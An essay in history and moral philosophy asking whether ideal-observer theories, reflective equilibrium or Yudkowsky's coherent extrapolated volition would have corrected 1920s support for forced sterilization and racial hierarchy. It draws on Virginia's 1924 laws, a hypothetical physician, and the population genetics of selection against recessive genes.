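# Would Idealized Preferences Have Corrected the Moral Errors of the 1920s?

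## Eugenics and racial hierarchy in the 1920s, and the question asked about them

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, an English polymath, introduced the word in 1883. By the 1920s, eugenics had research institutes, university courses, lobbyists and a growing body of law, most of it in the United States. Many of its supporters also believed in racial hierarchy, the doctrine that races differ by nature in worth or ability and that the law may treat them unequally. Doctors, professors and social reformers held these views, often with a clear conscience.

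According to several theories in moral philosophy, what counts is what people would want if they were better informed, more consistent and had thought for longer, rather than what they want now. This step from actual to improved preferences is called idealization. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had matured further together, wherever those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The 1920s are a hard test for all such ideas. If someone in 1925 had built an AI to serve the idealized preferences of educated people, would it have dropped their worst moral views?

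The moral errors in question are support for coercive eugenics, such as forced sterilization, and belief in racial hierarchy. Voluntary eugenics is a poor test case because people still disagree about it. The philosopher Wilson (2020) notes in *Dehumanization, Disability, and Eugenics* that some of his colleagues defend "liberal" or "moderate" versions that respect individual choice, while many people with disabilities see these versions as the old project of eliminating people like themselves.

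### What the laws did

Indiana passed the world's first sterilization law in 1907, and thirty-one other states eventually followed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*. *Eugenics*, a state-by-state survey by the sociologist Kaelber, puts the number of people sterilized under these laws at more than 60,000. Nobody has firm figures for the late 1960s and the 1970s, and Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* gives a range of 60,000 to 150,000. California alone accounted for about 20,000 operations between 1909 and 1960. Elsewhere the numbers stayed fairly low until 1927, when the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*, and they peaked in the 1930s and 1940s. The 1920s therefore matter more for the laws that legislatures were willing to pass than for the number of operations.

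The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the sexual sterilization of inmates* (1924), whose drafters wrote their reasons into the text, was approved on 20 March of that year and covered five state institutions. The superintendent of an institution petitioned its board of directors to have an inmate sterilized. The inmate and a guardian received at least thirty days' notice, and the inmate could attend the hearing with a lawyer. The board then had to find that the inmate was insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic; that by the laws of heredity he or she was "the probable potential parent of socially inadequate offspring"; that the operation would not harm the inmate's general health; and that it would promote the welfare of both the inmate and society. The decision could be appealed to the circuit court and then to the state's highest court. The act did not require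 the inmate's consent. Virginia sterilized an estimated 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972, according to the National Archives' *Virginia Sterilization Act* (1925).

The state's racial law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to preserve racial integrity* (1924), carries the same date. Usually called the Racial Integrity Act, it forbade white people to marry anyone who was not white. Virginia had banned interracial marriage since the seventeenth century, but the act defined a white person as one with "no trace whatsoever of any blood other than Caucasian". The one exception was for people with a sixteenth or less of American Indian ancestry and no other non-white ancestry. Clerks had to withhold a marriage licence if they had reason to doubt that an applicant was white, and anyone who wilfully registered a false race faced a year in the penitentiary. Walter Plecker, a physician and the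 state registrar of vital statistics, was in charge of the records. Plecker (1924), in *The New Virginia Law to Preserve Racial Integrity*, estimated that the state had 10,000 to 20,000 or more "near white" people, and he meant to stop them from passing as white.

Two months later racial selection became federal policy. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Immigration Act on 26 May 1924 after it passed with strong support in Congress, according to the introduction to the U.S. Congress' *An Act to Limit the Immigration of Aliens into the United States* (1924). The act cut each nationality's yearly quota from 3 percent of its foreign-born population in the 1910 census to 2 percent of that population in the 1890 census. Few immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived by 1890, so their countries' quotas shrank to almost nothing. The yearly total fell from about 350,000 to 165,000,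 and the act shut out immigrants from Asia altogether. The Conversation's *A century ago, anti-immigrant backlash almost closed America's doors* quotes Representative Albert Johnson, one of the act's sponsors, who had warned a House committee of "a stream of alien blood".

Europe passed sterilization laws later, beginning with the Swiss canton of Vaud in 1928 and Denmark in 1929. Germany's law dates from July 1933, six months into Nazi rule, and Wilson dates those of Norway, Sweden and Finland to 1934 and 1935. Britain never passed one, but it had active eugenics societies with prominent members, so the lack of a law there is weak evidence of what educated people believed. The German programme was much larger than the others, with about 350,000 compulsory sterilizations between 1934 and 1945 in Kaelber's figures. The democracies look worse in his comparison of rates. At its peak, from the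 late 1920s to the late 1930s, Delaware sterilized 18 of every 100,000 residents a year, compared with 75 to 80 at Germany's peak.

### Who supported them

Support for these laws crossed political lines and included prominent people and institutions, which complicates the question. Jewish Currents' *American Eugenics and German Nazism* lists social scientists, philanthropists, judges, educators and clergy as supporters of the movement, both progressive and conservative, and adds that Harvard, Yale and Princeton taught eugenics. The Carnegie Institution and the Rockefeller Foundation provided some of the movement's funding. Alexander Graham Bell and David Starr Jordan, the president of Stanford, belonged to the first American body with a eugenics committee. Women's clubs lobbied for eugenic institutions across the Deep South. The economist Irving Fisher praised eugenics as humanitarian and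 patriotic, and as a way to lower taxes. Further left, *Eliminating the Inferior*, a history of sterilization programmes, finds socialists and communists among the eugenicists of the 1930s, who saw sterilization as a humane way to prevent disabilities they believed were genetic.

Some people supported eugenics but rejected racial hierarchy. W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black sociologist and civil rights leader, favoured a form of eugenics but denied that white people were superior. He thought that the best of each race were equals, and that the "fit" of every race should be the ones to have children. A procedure that corrected one of these errors might not correct the other, so each needs a separate test.

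Public agreement is harder to measure because regular opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s. The nearest early figures come from a poll that *Fortune* magazine published in 1937. Two-thirds of respondents supported eugenic sterilization of "mental defectives", 63 percent supported sterilizing criminals, and only 15 percent opposed both. The poll reflects opinion in 1937, after a decade of legal sterilization under *Buck v. Bell* and several years of economic depression. It also covers the general public, while the question here is about the educated, and it provides no evidence about views on race. Still, a majority that large suggests that support for sterilization was not limited to a small minority.

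### Fact, value and policy

The belief that "the state should sterilize the feeble-minded" has at least three parts, which the preamble to Virginia's act sets out almost separately. The first is a factual claim, that experience has shown heredity to play an important part in transmitting "insanity, idiocy, imbecility, epilepsy and crime". The second is a value claim, that the welfare of society justifies operating on a person who has not agreed. (The act also appeals to the inmate's own good, since a sterilized inmate could leave the institution and earn a living.) The third is the policy, which is supposed to follow from the other two.

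The belief in racial hierarchy also combined factual and moral claims, though they are harder to separate. In 1924 Plecker wrote that the white and Black races "cannot live in close contact without injury to the higher", which the Jamestown-Yorktown Foundation quotes. Most of this is a prediction about what happens when races mix, and evidence could refute it. But "higher" might refer to measured ability, which is also a matter of fact, or it might mean that white people's interests count for more, which no measurement can directly test. Plecker probably meant both.

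Separating these parts matters because the operations that make up idealization act on different parts. Giving people the facts corrects factual claims, but it affects a value claim only if the person held the value because of the facts. A policy can also continue after its original argument fails, if someone supplies another. Astral Codex Ten recounts that India's government presided over about eight million sterilizations in two years in the mid-1970s, many of them forced. The factual premise was overpopulation rather than a theory of heredity, but the value claim was much the same as in Virginia, that a public emergency outranks a person's say over his or her own body.

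The racial laws may have depended even less on their science. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Immigration Act of 1924 (The Johnson-Reed Act)*, the act's most basic purpose was "to preserve the ideal of U.S. homogeneity". Someone can want a homogeneous country without believing that foreigners are inferior, and such a person has no mistake about genetics to correct. In *Miscegenation, Eugenics, and Racism*, the legal historian Lombardo traces Virginia's marriage law through the private letters of two men who lobbied for it. He describes eugenics as bolstering the case for the law, and he connects the lobbyists with the Anglo-Saxon Clubs, a white supremacist organization. If eugenics only reinforced what these men already believed, losing that support would not have changed their views much.

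A good reply to this is that values depend partly on facts, and people often discount someone's rights because they believe something false about that person. The point came up in a discussion of *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, the philosopher Buchanan's case study of coercive eugenics. Stephen Kershnar read Buchanan as blaming both bad empirical work and a misunderstanding of rights. Another reader saw a closer link between the two, in that societies did take rights into account but wrongly discounted them for bogus reasons supplied by bogus experts. On that reading, better facts would have corrected some of the values too. How much they would have corrected is an empirical question about particular people, and it is easier to think about using one of them as an example.

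### A physician in 1925

A hypothetical physician of about fifty practises in an eastern American city in 1925 and sits on the board of a state institution. He is considerate to his patients, votes for progressive candidates and reads the public health journals. He favours sterilization and the new immigration quotas, and could give reasons for both if asked.

| | Factual claims | Value claims | Policy |
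|---|---|---|---|
| **Sterilization** | Feeble-mindedness is simply inherited, as eye colour is. The feeble-minded have more children than other people, so their share of the population is growing. The operation is safe and nearly painless. | The public good outranks an individual's bodily liberty, at least when the individual cannot judge well for himself. | The state should sterilize inmates of its institutions after a hearing, with or without their consent. |
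| **Race** | Races differ by nature in intelligence and character, and northern Europeans stand at the top. Immigrants from elsewhere bring inferior heredity, which schooling cannot change. | A nation may put the preservation of its own stock first. People of the "lower" races count for somewhat less. | Congress should keep the 2 percent quotas on the 1890 census and the exclusion of Asians. |

The middle column lists his starting values, meaning the moral judgments and other values he holds before any idealization. Some are more alien to a modern reader than others. Most people today accept that the public good sometimes outranks bodily liberty, as when a health authority quarantines someone with a dangerous infection, but hardly anyone would admit to thinking that some races count for less.

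The invented physician has a real counterpart in Plecker, who took his medical degree in 1885, worked as a county public health officer, and helped halve the death rate at birth there, according to the National Park Service's *Racial Integrity Act*. In October 1924 he defended Virginia's racial law before the American Public Health Association in Detroit, and the association's journal printed the address as *Virginia's Attempt to Adjust the Color Problem* (1925). His profession gave him a platform, though one prominent medical editor ridiculed his methods. But Plecker was a campaigner, while the invented physician believes roughly what the experts of his day have told him. Choosing a follower favours idealization somewhat, since a man who took his opinions from experts should be easier to correct with better ones. If idealization fails with him, it would very likely have failed with Plecker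 too.

If the physician had an AI that obeyed actual opinion, it would take his policies as instructions and so preserve the errors. It would draft the petitions to the board and calculate the quotas, presumably faster and with fewer mistakes than the clerks of 1925, and it would correct his beliefs about genetics only if he asked. Obeying the majority instead would not help, judging by the *Fortune* poll.

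An AI that follows idealized opinion starts from what the physician says he wants, then asks what he would want for his patients and his country if he knew the relevant facts, had removed the contradictions from his moral judgments and had thought about the matter for much longer. It acts on that answer even when the actual physician objects. The AI refuses to help with sterilization if the idealized physician would give it up, but if he would still favour it, the AI goes ahead and can cite his considered judgment as its authority. The outcome therefore depends on what the idealization consists of, and the theories that recommend it differ on this.

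## How three procedures turn actual preferences into idealized ones

Moral philosophers had two ways of idealizing preferences before Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a third for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. One is to imagine a perfectly informed observer or advisor. The other, reflective equilibrium, is to adjust a person's moral judgments and principles until they fit together. Arbital's online reference entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists both among the closest antecedents of the theory behind coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The three procedures differ in what they start from, what they may change and where they stop, and these differences determine which of the physician's beliefs are open to correction.

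### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine them all. He has no personal stake in the matter and no passions that could sway him, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right.

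This procedure takes an act or a policy and yields the observer's reaction to it. It doesn't use anyone's actual preferences, so it replaces the physician instead of improving him. An observer with no personal stake cannot favour a race because it is his own, but he could still give more weight to gifted people than to others. The only requirement on Firth's list that might prevent this is that the observer be normal. In 1925 a normal educated person might well have given gifted people more weight.

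An ideal advisor is a version of one particular person. Rosati (1995) applies the term to accounts of a person's own good that Henry Sidgwick suggested in the nineteenth century and that John Rawls, Richard Brandt and others later advanced. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to two ideas that seem to conflict: that reason can directly criticize only beliefs, and that some of our motives are irrational. These accounts reconcile the two ideas because some motives depend on beliefs and will change if the beliefs do.

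Brandt's procedure, from his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, tests whether desires survive exposure to relevant information. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly brings this information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, although it leaves out much of what therapists do. He excluded evaluative language, the influence of anyone's prestige, rewards and punishments, and artificial states such as induced relaxation, because any of these could introduce values. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. Brandt then proposed that we talk about what people rationally desire instead of what is good.

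Two details of the test limit how much it could reform the physician. Brandt limited the information to what is available, which by his definition, as Velleman (1988) gives it, means what the science of the person's own day accepts, together with what public evidence and logic support. The physician therefore confronts only the evidence of 1925, not what geneticists discovered later. Brandt also accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of information would remove them, and he classed those desires as rational. Sennett objects that this makes an alcoholic's desire to drink rational even if he keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If the physician absorbed a contempt for other races at the age of five and no fact could remove it, that contempt would count as rational for the same reason.

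Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses the informed self differently. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances, which turns A into A+. Railton then considers what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. He does not use what A+ wants for himself, because A+'s situation has changed too much for that to be useful (A+ has no need of more information, for instance). Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, which are what is good for Lonnie.

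The procedure ends once A+ is fully informed, and it assumes that A+ would then have the same desires whatever the order of learning, which Railton grants is "a big 'if'". A large change of belief can happen as a series of small ones, and if a different order left A+ with different desires, the procedure would have no single answer.

Whether Lonnie drinks milk affects only Lonnie, but the errors of the 1920s harmed other people. An account of a person's own good can be correct and still give no grounds for protecting an inmate of a Virginia institution. Railton concedes that his account may count repulsive things as part of someone's good, because some people might need such things to flourish, given how they are made. If humiliating others made a man's life go well, it would be good for him, but it could still be wrong. Railton uses a separate standard for rightness, which is what it would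 be rational to approve if everyone had full and vivid information and the interests of everyone affected counted equally.

This second standard excludes the physician's view that people of the "lower" races count for somewhat less, because it gives everyone the same weight whatever the idealized physician might think. But it may keep his view that the public good outranks bodily liberty. Railton's standard adds up interests and favors the highest total, so it would permit compulsory sterilization if the gains to everyone else were large enough. An AI that followed this standard would also no longer be doing what the idealized physician wants, since the equal weights come from Railton.

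Brandt tried to derive morality from rational desire alone. He asked which moral code fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in, and he thought they would choose a broadly utilitarian code, one that serves general welfare. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical study of the argument, replies that the choice depends mainly on whether the person was benevolent to begin with, and much less on the exposure to facts. The physician is benevolent towards his patients, but it is unclear how far his benevolence extends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that an act is right if fully rational people would all want it done in the circumstances, and that such people would converge in what they want. On this view, a fully rational physician and a fully rational inmate would agree about the operation.

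### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls set out reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it. The procedure starts from what a person already judges to be right and wrong, without advice from an informed version of himself.

Reflective equilibrium starts only from "considered" judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those people make when they are reasonably well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls would also discard any judgment made with hesitation. The physician's support for sterilization easily meets these requirements, since he reads the journals, decides cases without anger and earns nothing by them. But the requirements may exclude his doubt. If an inmate begs him not to sign, he may feel for a moment that signing would be wrong, then put the feeling down to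 softness. Critics of Rawls's confidence requirement have a similar case in mind, in which someone on the far right feels faintly drawn to equality but cannot build on the feeling because it is too weak to be admitted.

The person then looks for general principles that would account for the judgments, and revises whichever of the two is easier to give up. In the narrow version, the principles have to match the initial judgments, apart from minor irregularities that the person smooths out. Narrow equilibrium would give the physician a tidier statement of what he already believes. Rawls and Daniels recommended the wide version, in which he also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from psychology, biology and other fields. He may then revise any judgment, including those he was surest of. The *Encyclopedia* even allows for something like a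 conversion, in which a person takes up a whole new moral outlook.

Wide equilibrium therefore permits every change a modern reader would want the physician to make, but it requires none of them, because a principle or theory has no effect until the person finds it convincing. Rawls called the firmest judgments "provisional fixed points", and his examples included the conviction that racial discrimination is wrong. Most of the physician's colleagues had no such conviction, so he would start with other fixed points, perhaps including a duty to preserve the national stock.

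Daniels added a condition that could help here. A background theory supports a moral principle only if the theory has support apart from the judgments that led to the principle. If the physician believes in inborn racial differences partly because he already thinks the races should be unequal, his racial science adds nothing to the case for inequality. He would have to set it aside or find independent evidence for it. But the condition works only if he recognizes why he holds the belief, and people are often poor judges of that.

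The process stops when principles and judgments agree. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this point if it meant considering every possible principle and argument. He also accepted that there may be more than one stopping point, even for a single person, and that the person's initial judgments and course of reflection may affect where they end up. T. M. Scanlon, a later defender of the method, pointed out that someone can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still reach principles that others have no reason to accept. The method is therefore safer as philosophy than as an instruction to a machine, because a colleague can reject the physician's carefully reasoned case for sterilization, while an AI ordered to act on his equilibrium would proceed.

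### Coherent extrapolated volition

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, begins its case for CEV with the ancient Greeks, who have to tell a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) what to do. If they gave it their own values, it would pursue glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have to live with that. They could not tell it to do what is right, because a machine needs a question it can compute. Letting their values drift would be no better, because many changes of value are not improvements. The suggested answer is to specify which kinds of change count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. The Greeks could have agreed to that without knowing where it led, and so could a eugenicist in the 1920s.

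The 2004 essay starts with a simple example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and the wish for box B his volition. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what he would choose after improvements such as learning where the diamond is. The AI would do this for all of humanity, using models of individual minds as detailed as the task requires. Yudkowsky describes the improvements in a series of clauses, which he calls poetic and then explains.

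"Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. It would also give the physician all the AI's information about heredity, including what no scientist of 1925 had discovered, so it goes further than Brandt's test. "Thought faster" means having more time and intelligence to work on the same problem. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a simpler way after another week's thought. The physician, similarly, might apply his principles to cases he has never considered, such as his own relatives.

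The condition "were more the people we wished we were" lets people's ideals correct their impulses. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. It concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. The same inspection could reveal that a physician who cites public health is really motivated by disgust at poor immigrants. But this would help only if he considered the disgust a fault, and he might wish for more of it if he considered it a healthy instinct.

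The clause "had grown up farther together" also requires the AI to predict how people would influence one another over time, because Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate what someone would become alone in a padded cell. Under the remaining clauses, the AI acts only where the extrapolations converge and the wishes support one another. People's own views determine which of their desires should enter the extrapolation, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated people would want that.

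Yudkowsky uses three provisional measures of how far to trust a result. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can predict is perhaps a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you did not. Distance is how hard the result would be to explain to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would need long education and argument before the result became obvious, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible. Dropping sterilization because the genetics is wrong might be a short-distance change for the physician, who respects experts. Full racial equality is probably at medium distance.

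Wishes will conflict, and the AI would weigh their strength and clarity as well as how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. It should also be easier to block agreement than to create it, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. These rules would favour people facing sterilization, whose objection is likely to be much stronger than the average voter's approval. But Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rules in the same essay. He decided they belonged mainly to a later stage, after humanity's extrapolated wishes had been consulted about the procedure, because early compromises might make better rules hard to adopt.

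Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the AI leaves their options open. If the whole extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in an orderly way instead of guessing. Arbital compares harmless disagreement to disagreement over pizza toppings, which the AI should leave to the people eating. Sterilization is a harder case for this policy, because an AI that found no agreement in 1925 and did nothing would have let Virginia's boards hold their hearings and the operations go ahead, even though it took no part in them.

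The proposal has safeguards in case the extrapolation goes wrong. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off before the final decision but could not adjust the result to their taste, and they should make about three attempts at most. He refused to write in a list of inalienable rights because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong, and the extrapolated people could add the right ones themselves.

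He also saw why a judge might do harm. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thought even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether ending slavery had been a mistake. A Last Judge from 1925, the year after Virginia tightened its ban on such marriages, could easily have reacted the same way and pressed the switch. The more moral progress an extrapolation contains, the more likely a judge from the starting year is to reject it.

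Arbital describes a more elaborate check in case most people would be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI checks whether the project's contributors, judging by their extrapolated wishes, would approve the result for everyone. If they would reject it, the AI runs the extrapolation again without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare. If the contributors would reject the new result too, the AI shuts down. The second extrapolation might exclude someone who cared nothing for other races, but it would probably still include the physician, since he believes that sterilization is good for the inmate too.

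CEV can thus change more than the other two procedures, and in principle it could change every belief in the physician's table. It also extrapolates the wishes of everyone then alive, so the physician's would be one set among about two billion. But Yudkowsky denied that the output would have any moral authority, and he did not feel obliged to agree with it. He presented CEV as a fair way for programmers to avoid imposing their own morality on everyone else.

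### Four operations

The three procedures combine four operations in different ways: correcting factual beliefs, making judgments consistent, adding experience and time, and choosing whose preferences count. Even if one operation would have corrected a moral error, a theory that uses it might not have.

| Operation | Ideal observers and advisors | Reflective equilibrium | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct facts** | Firth and Railton supply all the relevant non-moral facts. Brandt supplies only what the science of the day and public evidence support. | The wide version brings in background theories, which change a judgment only if the person finds them convincing. | The AI supplies what it knows, with no limit to the science of the day. |
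| **Make consistent** | Firth's observer is consistent by definition. Brandt and Railton correct faulty reasoning but may leave clashing values in place. | This is the core of the method. The person chooses which side of a conflict gives way. | More thought may remove contradictions. Those that remain count as muddle and weaken a wish. |
| **Add experience and time** | Vivid imagination stands in for experience. Brandt adds repetition. | Reflection has no time limit, but new experience is optional. | The AI predicts longer thought, personal growth and the influence of other people. |
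| **Choose whose preferences count** | Firth uses nobody's actual preferences. Brandt tests each person's own. Railton uses the person's own for his good and counts everyone affected equally for rightness. | Only the judgments of the person reflecting count. | All living people count, and strong, clear wishes carry more weight. |

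## Correcting the genetics behind sterilization

The physician of 1925 believes that feeble-mindedness passes from parent to child as simply as eye colour. Feeble-mindedness was a diagnosis of the period, roughly what doctors now call mild intellectual disability, though boards also applied it to people who were only poor or badly schooled. Most geneticists of the time wrongly thought that a single gene caused the condition. Even if they had been right, sterilization would have worked much more slowly than its supporters hoped, and anyone with school algebra could have shown this in 1925. An ideal advisor could therefore make a good start on correcting the physician's beliefs without any modern science.

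### Selection against a recessive gene

Geneticists believed the gene was recessive, meaning that it affects only people who inherit a copy from each parent. Someone with one copy is a healthy carrier and passes the gene to half of their children on average.

The frequency of the gene, *q*, is its share of all the copies at that place on the chromosomes. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a fraction *q*² of them have two copies and are affected, while 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. When 1 percent of people are affected, *q* is 0.1 and 18 percent are carriers.

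Now suppose no affected person has children. All parents are then carriers or people with no copy, and the frequency among them is *q*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*²), which simplifies to *q*/(1 + *q*). The frequency therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.091. The share of affected children is the square of the frequency, so it falls from 1 percent to 0.83 percent, a cut of 17.4 percent. If this continues for *n* generations, the frequency becomes *q*/(1 + *nq*).

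The formula is easier to follow in terms of 1/*q*, which grows by exactly one each generation, from 10 to 11 to 12. The condition becomes ten times rarer when 1/*q* reaches about 32, which takes 22 generations, or more than 600 years. It becomes a hundred times rarer after 90 generations.

| People affected | Generations since the start | Cut in the next generation | Copies of the gene held by carriers |
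|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 17.4% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 6% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 2% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 306 | 0.6% | 99.7% |

The last column explains the results in the others. Even at the start, carriers hold 90 percent of the copies of the gene, and sterilizing affected people does not remove those copies. On this model, 81 percent of affected children have two unaffected parents. The model also favours the programme, because it assumes that the authorities find every affected person before they have children and that these people would otherwise have had as many children as anyone else.

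The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1938), in *Heredity and Politics*, gave the extreme case of juvenile amaurotic idiocy, which blinds children from about the age of five and usually kills them before twenty. About 1 percent of Swedes carried the gene. Because the patients die before they can have children, a law to sterilize them would prevent practically no cases.

### How geneticists used the result

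Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, worked this out in 1917 with advice from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) reports that he calculated 22 generations for the first tenfold drop, another 68 for the second, and another 216 for the third. Starting from a more realistic 3 affected people per 1,000, Punnett estimated that reaching 1 in 100,000 would take over 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Opponents of sterilization put his numbers in their pamphlets.

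Punnett had not meant to help them. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that he was a convinced eugenicist, and he concluded that eugenicists needed a better method. He suggested identifying carriers, hoping that a single copy of the gene might have some visible effect, and restricting their reproduction too. At his starting frequency, this would have raised the share of people targeted from 3 in a thousand to about one in ten.

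Others had already started to worry about carriers. The American psychologist Henry Goddard was the leading authority on feeble-mindedness. In *Wanted*, an article on adoption, Goddard (1911) warned readers about a bright and attractive girl whose mother was feeble-minded, although no expert could find anything wrong with the girl herself. If the physician learned only that healthy people could be carriers, he might become more dangerous, because he would have a reason to suspect them.

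Learning more genetics would probably have stopped the physician. Penrose (1946), a geneticist who opposed eugenics, estimated that about two in three people carry at least one serious recessive defect. If so, any consistent programme against carriers would have to prevent most people from having children, quite possibly including the physician himself.

In 1924 the statistician R. A. Fisher answered Punnett in *The Eugenics Review*. He first kept Punnett's assumptions but gave the reduction after each generation instead of the time needed for each tenfold drop. Cases would fall by 17.4 percent in the first generation and by over 40 percent after three. Fisher then disputed the assumption of random mating. He believed that feeble-minded people sank to the lowest social class and married one another, which would concentrate the gene in affected people, where sterilization could remove it.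 He also suspected that several genes were at work, and he thought this more complicated theory of heredity improved the prospects of eugenics.

Fisher and Punnett agreed on the algebra. The 8,000 years will stand out to someone who wants to eliminate the condition, and the 17 percent to someone who wants fewer cases soon. Doctors heard about the near-term reductions. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race* (1929), a presidential address to a medical society in Bristol, cites Fisher for a one-third reduction in the first generation. It recommends that institutions release fertile patients only after sterilizing them, and it would extend the rule to deaf-mutes, people born blind and those with pronounced tuberculosis.

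The Eugenics Society, which led the British campaign, made the 17 percent figure central to a pamphlet in the summer of 1930. Doctors who worked in institutions did not believe it. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold said that only about one certified patient in twenty had a certified parent, so sterilizing such parents could cut the number of certified patients by 5 percent at most. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, reported that his patients' parents were mostly self-supporting people whom no sterilization law would reach. By the end of the year the Society had removed the 17 percent figure from its pamphlet.

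The Eugenics Society went on campaigning for sterilization. Parliament rejected its bill in July 1931, by 167 votes to 89. Aylward and McGuire show that the Society then extended its proposals to a much wider range of disabilities and began to argue that the poor should have access to an operation the rich could already buy. C. P. Blacker, its general secretary, expected little effect from sterilizing only mental defectives, and took this as a reason to include people somewhat below average intelligence. The Society was asking for voluntary sterilization, so this is indirect evidence about compulsory laws like Virginia's, but it is a clear example of a group keeping its policy after losing its main factual argument.

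Individual scientists often reacted in the same way. In *The Hidden Science of Eugenics* (1995), the historian Diane Paul and the biologist Hamish Spencer found that geneticists had understood the result since the 1910s, and that many still favoured sterilization or segregation because they considered a small reduction better than none. Paul and Spencer therefore reject the account in some popular histories that eugenics was a simple mistake about recessive genes and collapsed once somebody did the calculation. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* also concludes that most geneticists continued to think affected people should not have children.

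People remember the American biologist H. S. Jennings as a critic, and *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science* (Lockhart and Satya-Murti, 2024) names him among those who urged scepticism. In *The Biological Basis of Human Nature* (1930), Jennings explained how little sterilization could do about recessive genes, but he also held that society should stop a seriously defective gene wherever it could recognize one. The Spectator's review of the book, *Reasonable Eugenics* (1931), took it as a contribution to the eugenic cause. *The science of life*, a popular survey of biology by H. G. Wells, his son and the biologist Julian Huxley, was more favourable still, remarking of the six thousand sterilizations in California that "it would be difficult to find fault with the results."

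Haldane was much more hostile to the American laws, but he too saw some value in the expected benefit. In *Human Biology and Politics*, Haldane (1934) guessed that if no mental defectives had children, the next generation would have at most 20 percent fewer of them, and he called this "worth while". He accepted that biologists could legitimately ask for some defectives not to have children. His objections to compulsory sterilization were about the danger of the operation, the worth of the patient's consent and the likelihood that judges would pick on the poor.

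The physician would probably keep his policy after seeing the calculation if he thinks that preventing one case in six justifies operating on a stranger. But he might no longer see an emergency. A recessive gene that disappears slowly under selection also spreads slowly without it, and Haldane estimated that any natural increase would take thousands of years. A man who believes that the feeble-minded will overwhelm the country within his children's lifetimes may accept measures that he would reject if he thought there were thousands of years to find better ones.

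### The gene that did not exist

With full information, the physician would also learn that the recessive gene for feeble-mindedness did not exist. The best evidence for it had been Goddard's family trees, especially that of the "Kallikak" family in his 1912 book, but later researchers found them full of confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication. Some contemporaries objected early. In *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, Heron (1913) criticized similar American work for fallacious reasoning, though his main complaint was that it was holding back the true progress of eugenics.

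School records from Birmingham provided a direct test of whether one recessive gene caused mental deficiency. In 1933 a committee reported on 345 children who had at least one parent from a special school for mental defectives. Only 25 of the children were in such schools or awaiting examination for one. Most of the rest were normal, and 3 percent were above average. Thirteen had two defective parents. If one recessive gene had been the cause, all thirteen should have been defective, since their parents would have had no normal copy to pass on. Only one definitely was, and perhaps a second. Haldane used these records in 1938, and now estimated that sterilizing all certified defectives would reduce their number in the next generation by about 10 percent and prevent the births of perhaps ten times as many normal children.

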